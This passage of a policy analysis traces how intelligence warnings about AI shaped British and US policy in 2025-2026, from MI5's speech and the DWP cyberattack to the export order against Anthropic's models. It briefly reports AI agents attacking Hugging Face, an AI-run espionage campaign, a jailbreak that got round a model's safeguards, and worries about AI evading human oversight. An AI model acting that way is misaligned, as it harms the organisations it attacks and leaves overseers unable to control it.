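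Publication can distort later advice even if the original warning was honest. Rovner argues in *The Strategic Value of Threat Deflation* that agencies are reluctant to revise a public judgement because they would have to admit a mistake. American and British analysts did not seriously reconsider their views on Iraq even when UN inspectors returned and found no large stockpiles. MI6 has told an international audience that recursive self-improvement is imminent, so it will face the same temptation to stand by its judgement if progress slows.

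### AI as a security emergency

*Securitisation* is the scholarly term for the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. In its classic form, a speaker with authority presents something as a threat to survival and asks for exceptional measures, and the process succeeds if the audience accepts this. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that success shows only that the speaker was persuasive, not whether the danger is real.

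A study of 25 American texts and statements from government, technical organisations and the press found two ways of presenting AI as a security matter. In the first, speakers identify an adversary and call for urgent action, which can justify secrecy and measures outside normal politics. In the second, they describe risks with many causes and propose monitoring and regulation. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly of the second kind. The study favours this approach because it makes cooperation between countries easier to sustain. The sample is small and entirely American, but the distinction is useful elsewhere. The distillation advisory fits the first type because it named adversaries, and the institute's letter to Burnham fits the second because it described a risk that rival countries share.

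*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on advanced AI and geopolitics, argues that some warnings meet little resistance because people judge familiar technology by their own experience but have no experience of an abstract threat. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can dispute claims about chatbots, but very few people have watched AI do research inside a leading laboratory. Security agencies can also classify the information that critics would need.

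Similar language can also hide differences between countries. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words appear near each other in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European Union's texts and "robustness" in American ones. In Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most strongly associated with "stability". These associations can't reveal what intelligence analysts believe, but they suggest that Chinese and Western officials who warn about AI safety may be worried about different things.

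### Agencies as users of AI

Agencies that warn about AI also want to use it, which could influence their advice. They might play down dangers that would lead to restrictions on their own tools, or emphasise rivals' use of AI to justify buying more AI themselves. But officers who work with AI every day see its mistakes, which should improve their judgement.

Agencies vary in their enthusiasm for using AI. GCHQ's director has praised what frontier AI does for her agency. Smith and Maude concluded that Australia's agencies must successfully deploy it, and recommended AI training for all senior intelligence officials and common principles for what the agencies tell the public about AI. Canada's CSIS planned a trial in early 2026 of tools for transcription, translation and examining documents, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM. Canada's signals intelligence agency was already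 using machine learning to detect and classify malicious software.

New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence and security found that the country's two intelligence agencies were using AI cautiously. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) reports that neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. Staff used it for jobs such as sorting large amounts of data for people to analyse. The inspector-general had smaller complaints, including that guidance was scattered across the agencies' document systems and that some papers described the risks poorly.

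None of this shows that using AI has changed what agencies tell ministers. If an agency recommended limits that would also bind its own staff, that would be good evidence of its independence.

### Dependence on AI companies

Agencies learn much of what they know about frontier AI from the companies that make it. These companies decide which unreleased models outsiders may examine and which incidents to disclose, so an agency may fear losing access if it contradicts a company in public. Agencies may also adopt a company's view without any pressure, because nobody else has the data.

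Companies also use the language of national security for their own purposes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries must avoid regulating AI to win a race, examines what companies told the US government as it prepared its AI Action Plan that year. Amazon, for example, wrote that economic and security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". The paper argues that such language turns policy choices on which people can reasonably differ into questions of national survival. An agency that repeats a company's account of foreign competition may help the company resist regulation, even if the account is accurate.

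An agency would best show its independence by issuing a warning that harms the companies it relies on. The distillation advisory instead helped those companies by supporting their complaints against Chinese competitors. The AI Security Institute's letter, with its blunt verdict on current safeguards, was much less welcome to them, but the institute is not an intelligence agency.

A legal duty to report incidents would make governments less dependent on what companies choose to disclose. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes such a duty, modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. A government agency would learn about failures across the whole industry. But the proposal covers systems only after their public release, so it would miss failures in models that a company was still using internally.

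### Who can check secret advice

Ministers can question the analysts, but few other people can read what the analysts wrote. Smith and Maude wanted Australian analysts to hold round tables with policy departments and to acknowledge differences of opinion. Betts is sceptical of such remedies because a minister who hears several views may choose the most convenient, and people soon stop listening to an official whose job is to disagree.

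Parliamentary committees are more independent. Members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material, but ministers may withhold some of it, and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports. Members also have limited time and seldom have the expertise to assess a claim about AI research. Even when legislators see the full assessment, they can't freely tell voters what it contains. In October 2002 Congress received the secret estimate on Iraq three days before the CIA published a more confident public version. Senator Bob Graham criticised the published paper, but it still helped make the case for war.

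Inspectors can read files and interview staff, though they mainly check whether agencies act lawfully and properly. Horsley could establish how New Zealand's agencies used AI, but his review did not assess whether their warnings about it were sound. He put the technical and operational details in a classified report, so the public has to trust his summary. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency is also studying how the country's security agencies use and govern AI. Smith and Maude found Australia's oversight effective but under pressure from new technology and a growing intelligence community, and recommended modest extra support.

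Independent testers can check a claim about a model's abilities if the company gives them access, but they rarely see the secret assessment that relies on that claim.

Events usually test too few forecasts to show how good the forecasters are. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, points out that important events in national security are rare, that officials seldom state their uncertainty explicitly, and that the most important judgements are often secret. An inspector with access to the files could score even the secret judgements. The agency would record a probability and a deadline for each suitable judgement about AI, and the inspector would later publish the average score and the number of false alarms and missed threats, without revealing the judgements themselves. After a few years, ministers and the public would have a better idea of whether an agency was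 exaggerating.

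## What British ministers did with the warnings

Governments often fail to act on warnings, which political scientists call the *warning-response gap*. In *Warning about War* (2019), a study of warnings about armed conflict, Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto challenged the usual explanation that leaders did not want to listen. They treated a warning as an attempt at persuasion, which can fail because of who gives it, how they put it or what else is going on at the time. Hindsight also distorts how people judge these failures, because after a war breaks out they pick out the warnings that came true and forget how many false ones reached ministers in the same month.

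Ministers are more likely to believe a source with a good record. They are more likely to act if the warning includes a practical step they can take, and if the danger seems close but they still have time to prevent it. Even then, they have to weigh the remedy against their other aims, and in British AI policy the main competing aim has been economic growth.

McCallum's warning of October 2025 was credible, because few people carry more weight with ministers on security than the head of MI5, but it was otherwise weak. He placed the danger in the future, asked ministers for nothing and ended with the words "We're on the case", which the House of Lords Library quotes in context. A minister could therefore believe all of it and still see nothing to decide. The NCSC's warnings about hacking, by contrast, usually list things to do.

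It is hard to show that a warning caused a decision, even when the decision clearly came after it. The best evidence would be a paper in which a minister gave the warning as the reason, but such papers are mostly secret. Darren Jones, who then headed the Cabinet Office, told the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in January 2026 that senior ministers discuss threats about once a month in the National Security Council (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The council keeps its minutes private. Jones thought the committee was at least allowed to see the agenda headings, but its chair said that none had arrived.

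Jones also counted "the recent speeches from intelligence agency heads" among the ways the government had told the public about threats. If ministers regard these speeches as part of their own message, a policy that follows a speech may already have been planned.

### A new institute and a missing law

Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, nearly two years before McCallum spoke. Intelligence may have influenced the decision, because officials had drawn on it the week before in their paper on generative AI, and a testing institute could help supply the measurements they lacked. But scientists and company heads had warned of the risks much more prominently in public. In May 2023 hundreds of them, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sunak may have been responding to the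 intelligence, the public warnings or both.

The February 2025 renaming also came before the MI5 warning. The Labour government announced it under the headline "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver plan for change", presenting security as good for growth.

Legislation made less progress, and the House of Lords Library traces the delays. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the government repeated the promise in the King's Speech that July. In January 2025 the government said it would also give the institute a basis in law. In March a minister promised a public consultation "in due course". By June, The Guardian reported, ministers had dropped a short AI bill in favour of a broader one in the next session of Parliament. On 3 December, seven weeks after McCallum's speech, the technology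 secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she was considering action in "specific areas" rather than "a big all-encompassing bill".

The government had promised a law before MI5's public warning and became less ambitious after it. That doesn't prove that ministers ignored McCallum, who had not asked for a law. But if his warning had any effect on the bill, it was too weak to reverse that change.

### Ministers' answers to MI5

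Six days after the speech, a member of the House of Lords asked what the government thought of it and what action it was taking. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, replied on 5 November, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. He agreed that misuse or loss of control of AI "poses serious risks", and then described work in progress. He cited a strategy, an action plan and an agreement with the United States, all of which predated the speech. He also mentioned billions of pounds of American investment in British AI infrastructure, which might help the economy but would do little to keep an AI system under control.

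Hanson seems to have overstated the Home Office's work with its partners when he said it included "ensuring AI systems align with human values and operator intent". A year later, the AI Security Institute's directors told Burnham that nobody knew how to ensure this. Hanson also used the institute's old name nearly nine months after the government had changed it, so officials may have compiled the answer from older text.

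The government was also asked whether it had assessed the national security risk from superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses people. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd replied on 7 November that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". She described the institute's job of building up evidence but did not say whether anyone had assessed the risk.

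The effect of McCallum's words is clearer in the Lords debate of 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted them in the question he put down for debate, and told peers that ControlAI, a group campaigning against superintelligence, had helped him prepare his speech. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and seek an international agreement to prohibit it. MI5 had proposed none of these measures. Fairfax had spoken about AI in the Lords two years earlier, so he might well have sought a debate even without McCallum's words.

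Of the first eight speakers, two cited the head of MI5 and three cited heads or founders of AI companies. Fairfax cited both, and said Anthropic's chief executive had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Other peers raised different worries. Baroness Kidron thought the country was becoming dependent on American suppliers whose systems it could not inspect, and said AI would evade control because people had built systems "in which no one is responsible". Baroness Bennett doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, and was more concerned about public services that stop working when the power or data supply fails.

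Some people who were wary of regulation did take MI5's authority seriously. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, said she understood the fear that new laws would drive technology and growth abroad, but pointed to fears "expressed by the head of MI5 no less", as Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records. Two weeks later Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, also cited McCallum, along with Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign run largely by AI, and asked what mechanisms would keep people in control of such systems (Parallel Parliament).

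The government's position changed little. On 26 January it told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether it could be achieved, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, an MP asked Narayan about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He replied that nearly all AI should be regulated where people use it (Parallel Parliament). Under that approach, a health regulator would oversee a hospital's use of AI, for example, but the approach works less well for loss of control inside a developer's laboratory.

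### Loss of control in the risk registers

The National Risk Register, the government's published list of serious dangers to the country, helps officials decide which emergencies to prepare for. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, did not commit to including them. He said that the 2025 edition mentioned AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency, and that the technology department's own AI risk register included loss of control (Parallel Parliament).

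Officials had therefore recognised the danger in a departmental document, but had not treated it as a national emergency to plan for. Jarvis did not estimate how likely the scenarios were or how much damage they would cause. He also did not say when the department had added them, so it is unclear from his answer whether MI5 had any influence.

Loss of control could reasonably be left out of the national list because planners already prepare for consequences such as power cuts. Hospitals would need generators whether an AI system or a storm cut off a city's electricity. But the government later gave a reason to treat AI separately. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. If the damage took only an hour, a plan that gives officials a day to assemble would be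 of little use.

In March 2026 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy reported a gap between the government's security commitments and its plans for carrying them out, and "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for what. The committee was writing about national security as a whole, but AI is especially prone to this problem. The Home Office, the technology department and the Cabinet Office had each answered a question about the same danger within a four-month period.

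### The campaign over superintelligence

ControlAI wanted the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that the campaign had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians in December 2025 and more than 125 by July 2026. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who led the campaign, also wanted large investment in British AI, so she was not simply asking ministers to choose safety over growth.

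The campaigners had other material besides the useful quotation from MI5. Ahmed's account of the growing alarm in Westminster relies on two events in 2026: Anthropic's decision that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Berger complained that news outlets had given the attack too little attention.

The campaign's influence is hard to separate from that of a new prime minister. Berger credited Burnham with making AI a priority and giving the AI minister a seat at cabinet, both within weeks of taking office. Burnham's proposals in November still fell well short of what Fairfax had asked for. He spoke of "significant harm" rather than extinction, and called for people to keep control of AI but not for a ban on superintelligence.

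### The October measures

On 12 October 2026 ministers finally took a public step aimed directly at loss of control. The Cabinet Office said they would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the rules around it, to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. They would also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Neither promise created new rules. More concretely, the government extended a programme that uses frontier AI to search its systems for weaknesses, after two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

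McCallum had spoken almost exactly a year before, and several possible causes were more recent. The July break-in was probably the most important. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what rules existed for reporting such incidents and whether companies' voluntary promises were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Five weeks later, the government's package included incident reporting. RAND had already told the government in July 2025 to consider making companies report loss of control.

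Companies also have routes to ministers. In the same letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public body that funds research. Such contacts make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a minister's view came from an agency, a company or a former colleague who now works for a company.

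### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other British department. On the evening of 25 November 2026 its staff detected suspicious activity, and the next day they took many online services down as a precaution. *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people could not make new online claims for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, or for personal independence payment, a disability benefit. It also lists Tell Us Once, which lets bereaved families report a death to several parts of government at once, among the affected services.

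Existing payments continued. The Department for Work and Pensions brought in 600 extra staff to answer phones and restored the universal credit website after six days. Online services for pensions and personal independence payments were still down on 2 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). Some of the affected systems held personal data, but the department had found no evidence that anyone had taken it.

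On the same day, ministers and officials said different things about AI's part in the attack. The wordings below are from Martin (2026), *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*.

| Speaker, 30 November | Claim about AI |
|---|---|
| Burnham, to a committee of MPs | The speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" the use of AI tools |
| Burnham, later in the same answer | "We are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack" |
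| Downing Street | The speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools |
| Pat McFadden, work and pensions secretary | His department believed that AI tools had enabled the attack |

The only evidence they gave was the attack's "speed and nature". Speed is weak evidence of AI use because attackers automated their work long before they had language models. In May 2017, for example, the WannaCry worm spread through National Health Service computers within hours.

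An investigator's conclusion depends a lot on what they believed beforehand. Suppose, as a rough example, that activity this fast is three times as likely in an attack that uses AI as in one that doesn't. An investigator who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. One who started at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. On the British yardstick, the first would say "likely" and the second "realistic possibility". To move from even odds to 95 per cent, the bottom of "almost certain", an investigator would need evidence 19 times as likely with AI as without it.

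The first investigator's starting point is more reasonable. Shortly before the attack the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" in attacks assisted by AI, and by late 2026 many criminals presumably used AI to write code, as other programmers did. But the phrase "AI-enabled" becomes less informative as such use becomes more common. Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers with one task or had carried out the attack itself. The government also didn't name a suspect or the agency that had made the judgement. The public record supports the word "likely" rather than "confirming", though investigators may have had better evidence that they could not publish.

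Ministers had a reason to emphasise AI, since a failure looks more excusable if the attacker had a powerful new tool. In January the government had admitted that it could not meet its target of protecting all public bodies from known vulnerabilities by 2030. If the intruders got in through an old, unfixed flaw, the main lesson would be the need for better maintenance. The attack also doesn't match the NCSC's forecast of AI-powered ransomware against critical infrastructure, because nobody has publicly reported a ransom demand.

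### What Burnham announced on 30 November

Burnham presented his responses to the DWP attack and the AI Security Institute's letter at the same committee hearing. Only some of the measures that appeared new that day actually were.

The Prime Minister's Office highlighted £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The £500 million was already in October's budget, so neither the attack nor the letter could have caused it. The NCSC's forecasts and the institute's tests of Mythos came early enough to have influenced the Treasury, though no published document shows that they did.

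Burnham responded to the attack by ordering an urgent investigation into the incident, an expert review of its lessons for other departments, and a rapid check of cyber defences across government. Martin found it unclear how the investigation would differ from what normally follows an attack on the government.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was older than either the attack or the letter, since the government had announced it in July 2024. The bill would:

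- strengthen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water
- bring data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers under the rules
- require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours
- increase fines for those that neglect security

On 30 November Burnham added a promise to amend the bill, most likely because of the attack. The new rules would legally require a private water company, for example, to report a serious attack within a day, but they did not cover government services such as those of the DWP, which pays the country's pensions. The amendment would not bring these services under the rules, but would commit ministers to review whether to do so.

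Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. This could reduce the confusion over responsibility, because a prime minister can settle disputes between departments. The committee's task is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so the conflict between growth and safety will continue inside it. The institute's letter may have affected the timing of the announcement, but Burnham had already promoted the AI minister and set up an AI taskforce before the institute wrote to him.

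### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's most ambitious proposal was an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to sign the compact at their summit that November, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The compact would rest on four principles he called guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

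There is direct evidence that warnings influenced this proposal. The Prime Minister's Office attributed Burnham's view of the danger to his conversations "over recent days" with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. He telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. The institute's letter is dated 29 November, so it cannot have prompted the calls, though the institute had probably given him similar advice in person.

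None of these advisers belonged to an intelligence agency. McCallum's warning was 13 months old, and Metreweli, the head of MI6, did not speak in Doha until five days after Burnham's announcement. The agencies may have briefed the prime minister privately, but on the public record, testers and company heads persuaded him, and Metreweli supported a policy he had already chosen.

The compact would be hard to put into practice. The first guardrail requires AI to do "what we want", but the institute's directors had just told Burnham that no known method could guarantee this. Governments would have to agree either to stop building the most capable models until someone finds one, or to accept less than the principle requires. The institute is due to publish proposed standards for discussion at the G20, and these will matter more than the principles because companies can be shown to have failed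 them. The G20 decides by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. President Trump, whose country has the leading developers, had dismissed the need for international guardrails in September.

A year is also a long time if the institute is right about the pace. In *Burnham*, Self (2026) quotes the institute's directors, who concluded that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is a good argument for acting before there is proof, but it also means that ministers would be unable for some time to tell a true warning from a false one.

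### The National Cyber Action Plan

The Cabinet Office published its plan for the country's cyber defences, the *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026), on 9 December 2026, as Burnham had promised. It was about a year late. Martin (2026) reports in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that officials first meant to publish it by the end of 2025. They had it nearly ready in July 2026 but postponed it when Keir Starmer resigned, then missed another date in mid-November. That month a House of Lords committee said the government "appears complacent" about "potentially catastrophic risks", including cyberattacks by Russia, China and Iran.

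A change of prime minister delayed the plan for months, even though the NCSC is a credible source and had told ministers and businesses what to do and given dates. This delay fits the research on warnings well.

The plan has more than 40 measures, according to the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026). The government will ban public bodies and some operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms to hackers. It will require medium-sized and large businesses to report ransomware attacks, and will give security companies a legal defence when they test other organisations' systems. It is spending £60 million on a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI for defence, and will open a centre in Manchester to train experts in AI-driven cyber threats. The £194 million behind these defences comes from the same budget as the £500 million that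 Burnham cited, so the two sums may overlap.

This is the clearest case of intelligence agencies shaping British policy on AI, because the government says it developed the plan with them, the police and more than 500 businesses. Jarvis's main argument, which the NCSC also made, was that AI exposes weaknesses organisations should have fixed long ago. He said "greater guardrails on AI alone" would not fix them. That is compatible with Burnham's call for guardrails, since organisations would still need basic security measures under a treaty, such as stronger passwords and updated hospital software, but those measures would not keep a self-improving AI system under control.

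The agencies had a part in the plan, but their warnings did not necessarily produce everything in it. Martin notes in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that officials first developed the ransom ban in 2024. The £2.5 billion that ministers advertised for offensive cyber operations came from June's defence investment plan, where it covered the armed forces' wider cyber and electronic capabilities. In January, Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser, had voiced a similar suspicion about resilience spending, asking Jones whether the government was "drawing a line around a whole load of existing capabilities".

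Apart from the ransom ban and its reporting rules, Martin found no new legal obligations in the version of the plan he saw. Most of the plan asks businesses to act voluntarily, and they have been slow to do so. Ministers wrote to every company in the FTSE 350, an index of large British firms, asking them to sign a cyber security pledge in July 2026, and fewer than 15 had signed when it launched. Officials wrote in the plan that the government "will not hesitate to intervene further" if the country's defences fall short, but set no test for judging whether they have. If ministers have done nothing more by the end of 2027, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they ignored the NCSC or judged that businesses had done enough.

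## What the United States government did with the warnings

In 2026, the United States government acted on some warnings about AI faster and more secretly than Britain did. In June, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models within about a day after other companies complained about them. In December, reporters learned that the NSA had asked leading AI companies to stop a line of research, and that the work had been halted for weeks.

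### How warnings reach the president and Congress

The president's daily brief is a classified summary of intelligence from the CIA and other agencies. It goes to the president and a few officials whom the president chooses. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees those agencies, is responsible for it. The government keeps these briefs secret for decades, so outsiders can't tell how often AI has come up.

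The director also presents an annual threat assessment to Congress. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, introduced the latest edition on 18 March 2026, alongside the heads of the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. She notes in her written testimony that the law requires this briefing, so holding it does not indicate growing alarm. The agencies also brief the intelligence committees in closed session, where members can ask about secret material.

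The NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, tells the operators of classified government systems which encryption to use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body, sets the encryption standards that most other organisations follow.

The annual assessments of 2025 and 2026 both treat AI largely as something rivals will use. In the 2025 edition, analysts judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and that its armed forces probably planned to use language models for deception and fake news. The 2026 edition calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", according to The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*. It covers AI in combat and economic competition but leaves out disinformation, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates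 AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) pointed out.

That omission may reflect policy as much as evidence. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced cuts to the centre in her office that tracked foreign influence campaigns. A reviewer in The National Interest (2026) was broadly favourable about the 2026 assessment, but complained that it hedged on specific cyber operations that adversaries were conducting. Analysts writing for the public have good reason to hedge, since details could alert the people running the operations, but the public version is therefore of little help to anyone deciding what to do about a particular threat.

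In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton therefore oversees intelligence on AI and helps make AI policy. If analysts found that the task force's plans were failing, their findings would reach the president through Clayton.

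### Chip controls and the case about China

Limits on selling advanced AI chips to China are the longest-running American policy on AI that officials have justified with claims about a rival's intentions. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for such sales. It argued that China used the chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own people. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and very few factories can make the best ones, so a government can restrict chips more easily than ideas.

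Outsiders can check part of the department's argument. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET study, identified 97 AI chips in public purchase records of the Chinese armed forces. American companies had designed nearly all of them. That is good evidence of military interest in American chips, though 97 are far too few to train a frontier model. It is up to the intelligence agencies to find out what the armed forces have bought in secret or rent from Chinese data centres.

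Someone who accepted the agencies' whole account of Chinese ambitions could have backed either banning chip sales to China or allowing them, because the choice depends on whether the sales slow China's own chip industry more than they help its AI developers. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China less advanced chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. That December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule of November 2026 tightened one part of the policy by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

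### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against an American AI model. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which was open to the public, and the more capable Mythos 5. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company test Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Other companies raised the alarm after those tests.

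The main events took place on 11 and 12 June, Washington time:

- Thursday evening to Friday morning: Amazon and at least five other companies contacted senior officials, as The Decoder reported. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, called a meeting at the White House.
- Friday morning: Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success.
- 1 p.m.: The government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", an Anthropic source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
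- 5.21 p.m.: Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick.
- About 10 p.m.: Users lost access to Fable.

Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

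The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) worked out from public accounts and conversations with experts that the department had used an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials usually control an export by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. With an "is informed" letter, they tell one company that it needs a licence, and the requirement applies at once. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is why the order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

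### Who raised the alarm, and whether it was justified

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with officials, who were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access, according to media reports summarised by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the models disappeared, which makes its warning more credible. But Amazon also develops its own models, and the public doesn't know the names or motives of the other five companies.

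Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under-secretary responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, S&P Global reported. Both accounts could be true, since a call may prompt an evaluation. If Thursday evening's calls prompted this one, officials had less than a day to complete it.

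The role of intelligence agencies is unclear. *Inside the Whirlwind 24 Hours* (2026), an unsigned blog retelling, states that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings. Having the agency check a company's claim about a competitor would be sensible, because it has no product to sell. But an anonymous blog is weak evidence, and if it is right, the NSA was assessing someone else's warning, not giving the first one.

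Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Officials replied that they felt they had proof of a risk, and one called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

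Anthropic and the government seem to have been assessing different risks. Anthropic compared what the demonstration had produced with what attackers could already get elsewhere, and by that comparison withdrawing Fable achieved very little. Officials may have been thinking about what attackers could get with a better jailbreak. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find one that worked across many kinds of request, although no tester had yet done so. The government published nothing that would let an outsider judge how close anyone was to finding one.

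In late June the government let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce". The order may have won real improvements in safety, or officials may have overreacted and the commitments let them back down without embarrassment.

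Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to set out the process in law, with decisions "grounded in technical facts".

### The encryption alarm of December 2026

Secure connections on the internet mostly depend on public-key cryptography. A bank publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret the key that unlocks it. Working out the secret key from the public one requires solving a mathematical problem that would take far too long with known methods. In the widely used RSA system, for example, the attacker has to find two very large prime numbers from their product alone. A big enough quantum computer could do this quickly, so NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on other problems.

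During 2026, AI models found a different way to approach some of these problems. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that they were making faster progress than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

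On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office said in a joint public statement that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They added that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA urged the owners of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Eight large technology companies backed the call, and Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, quoted a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

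Trump had already signed an executive order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. The companies' discoveries made that policy more urgent. Officials could tell organisations exactly how to respond, but they can't yet do that for AI systems that escape human control.

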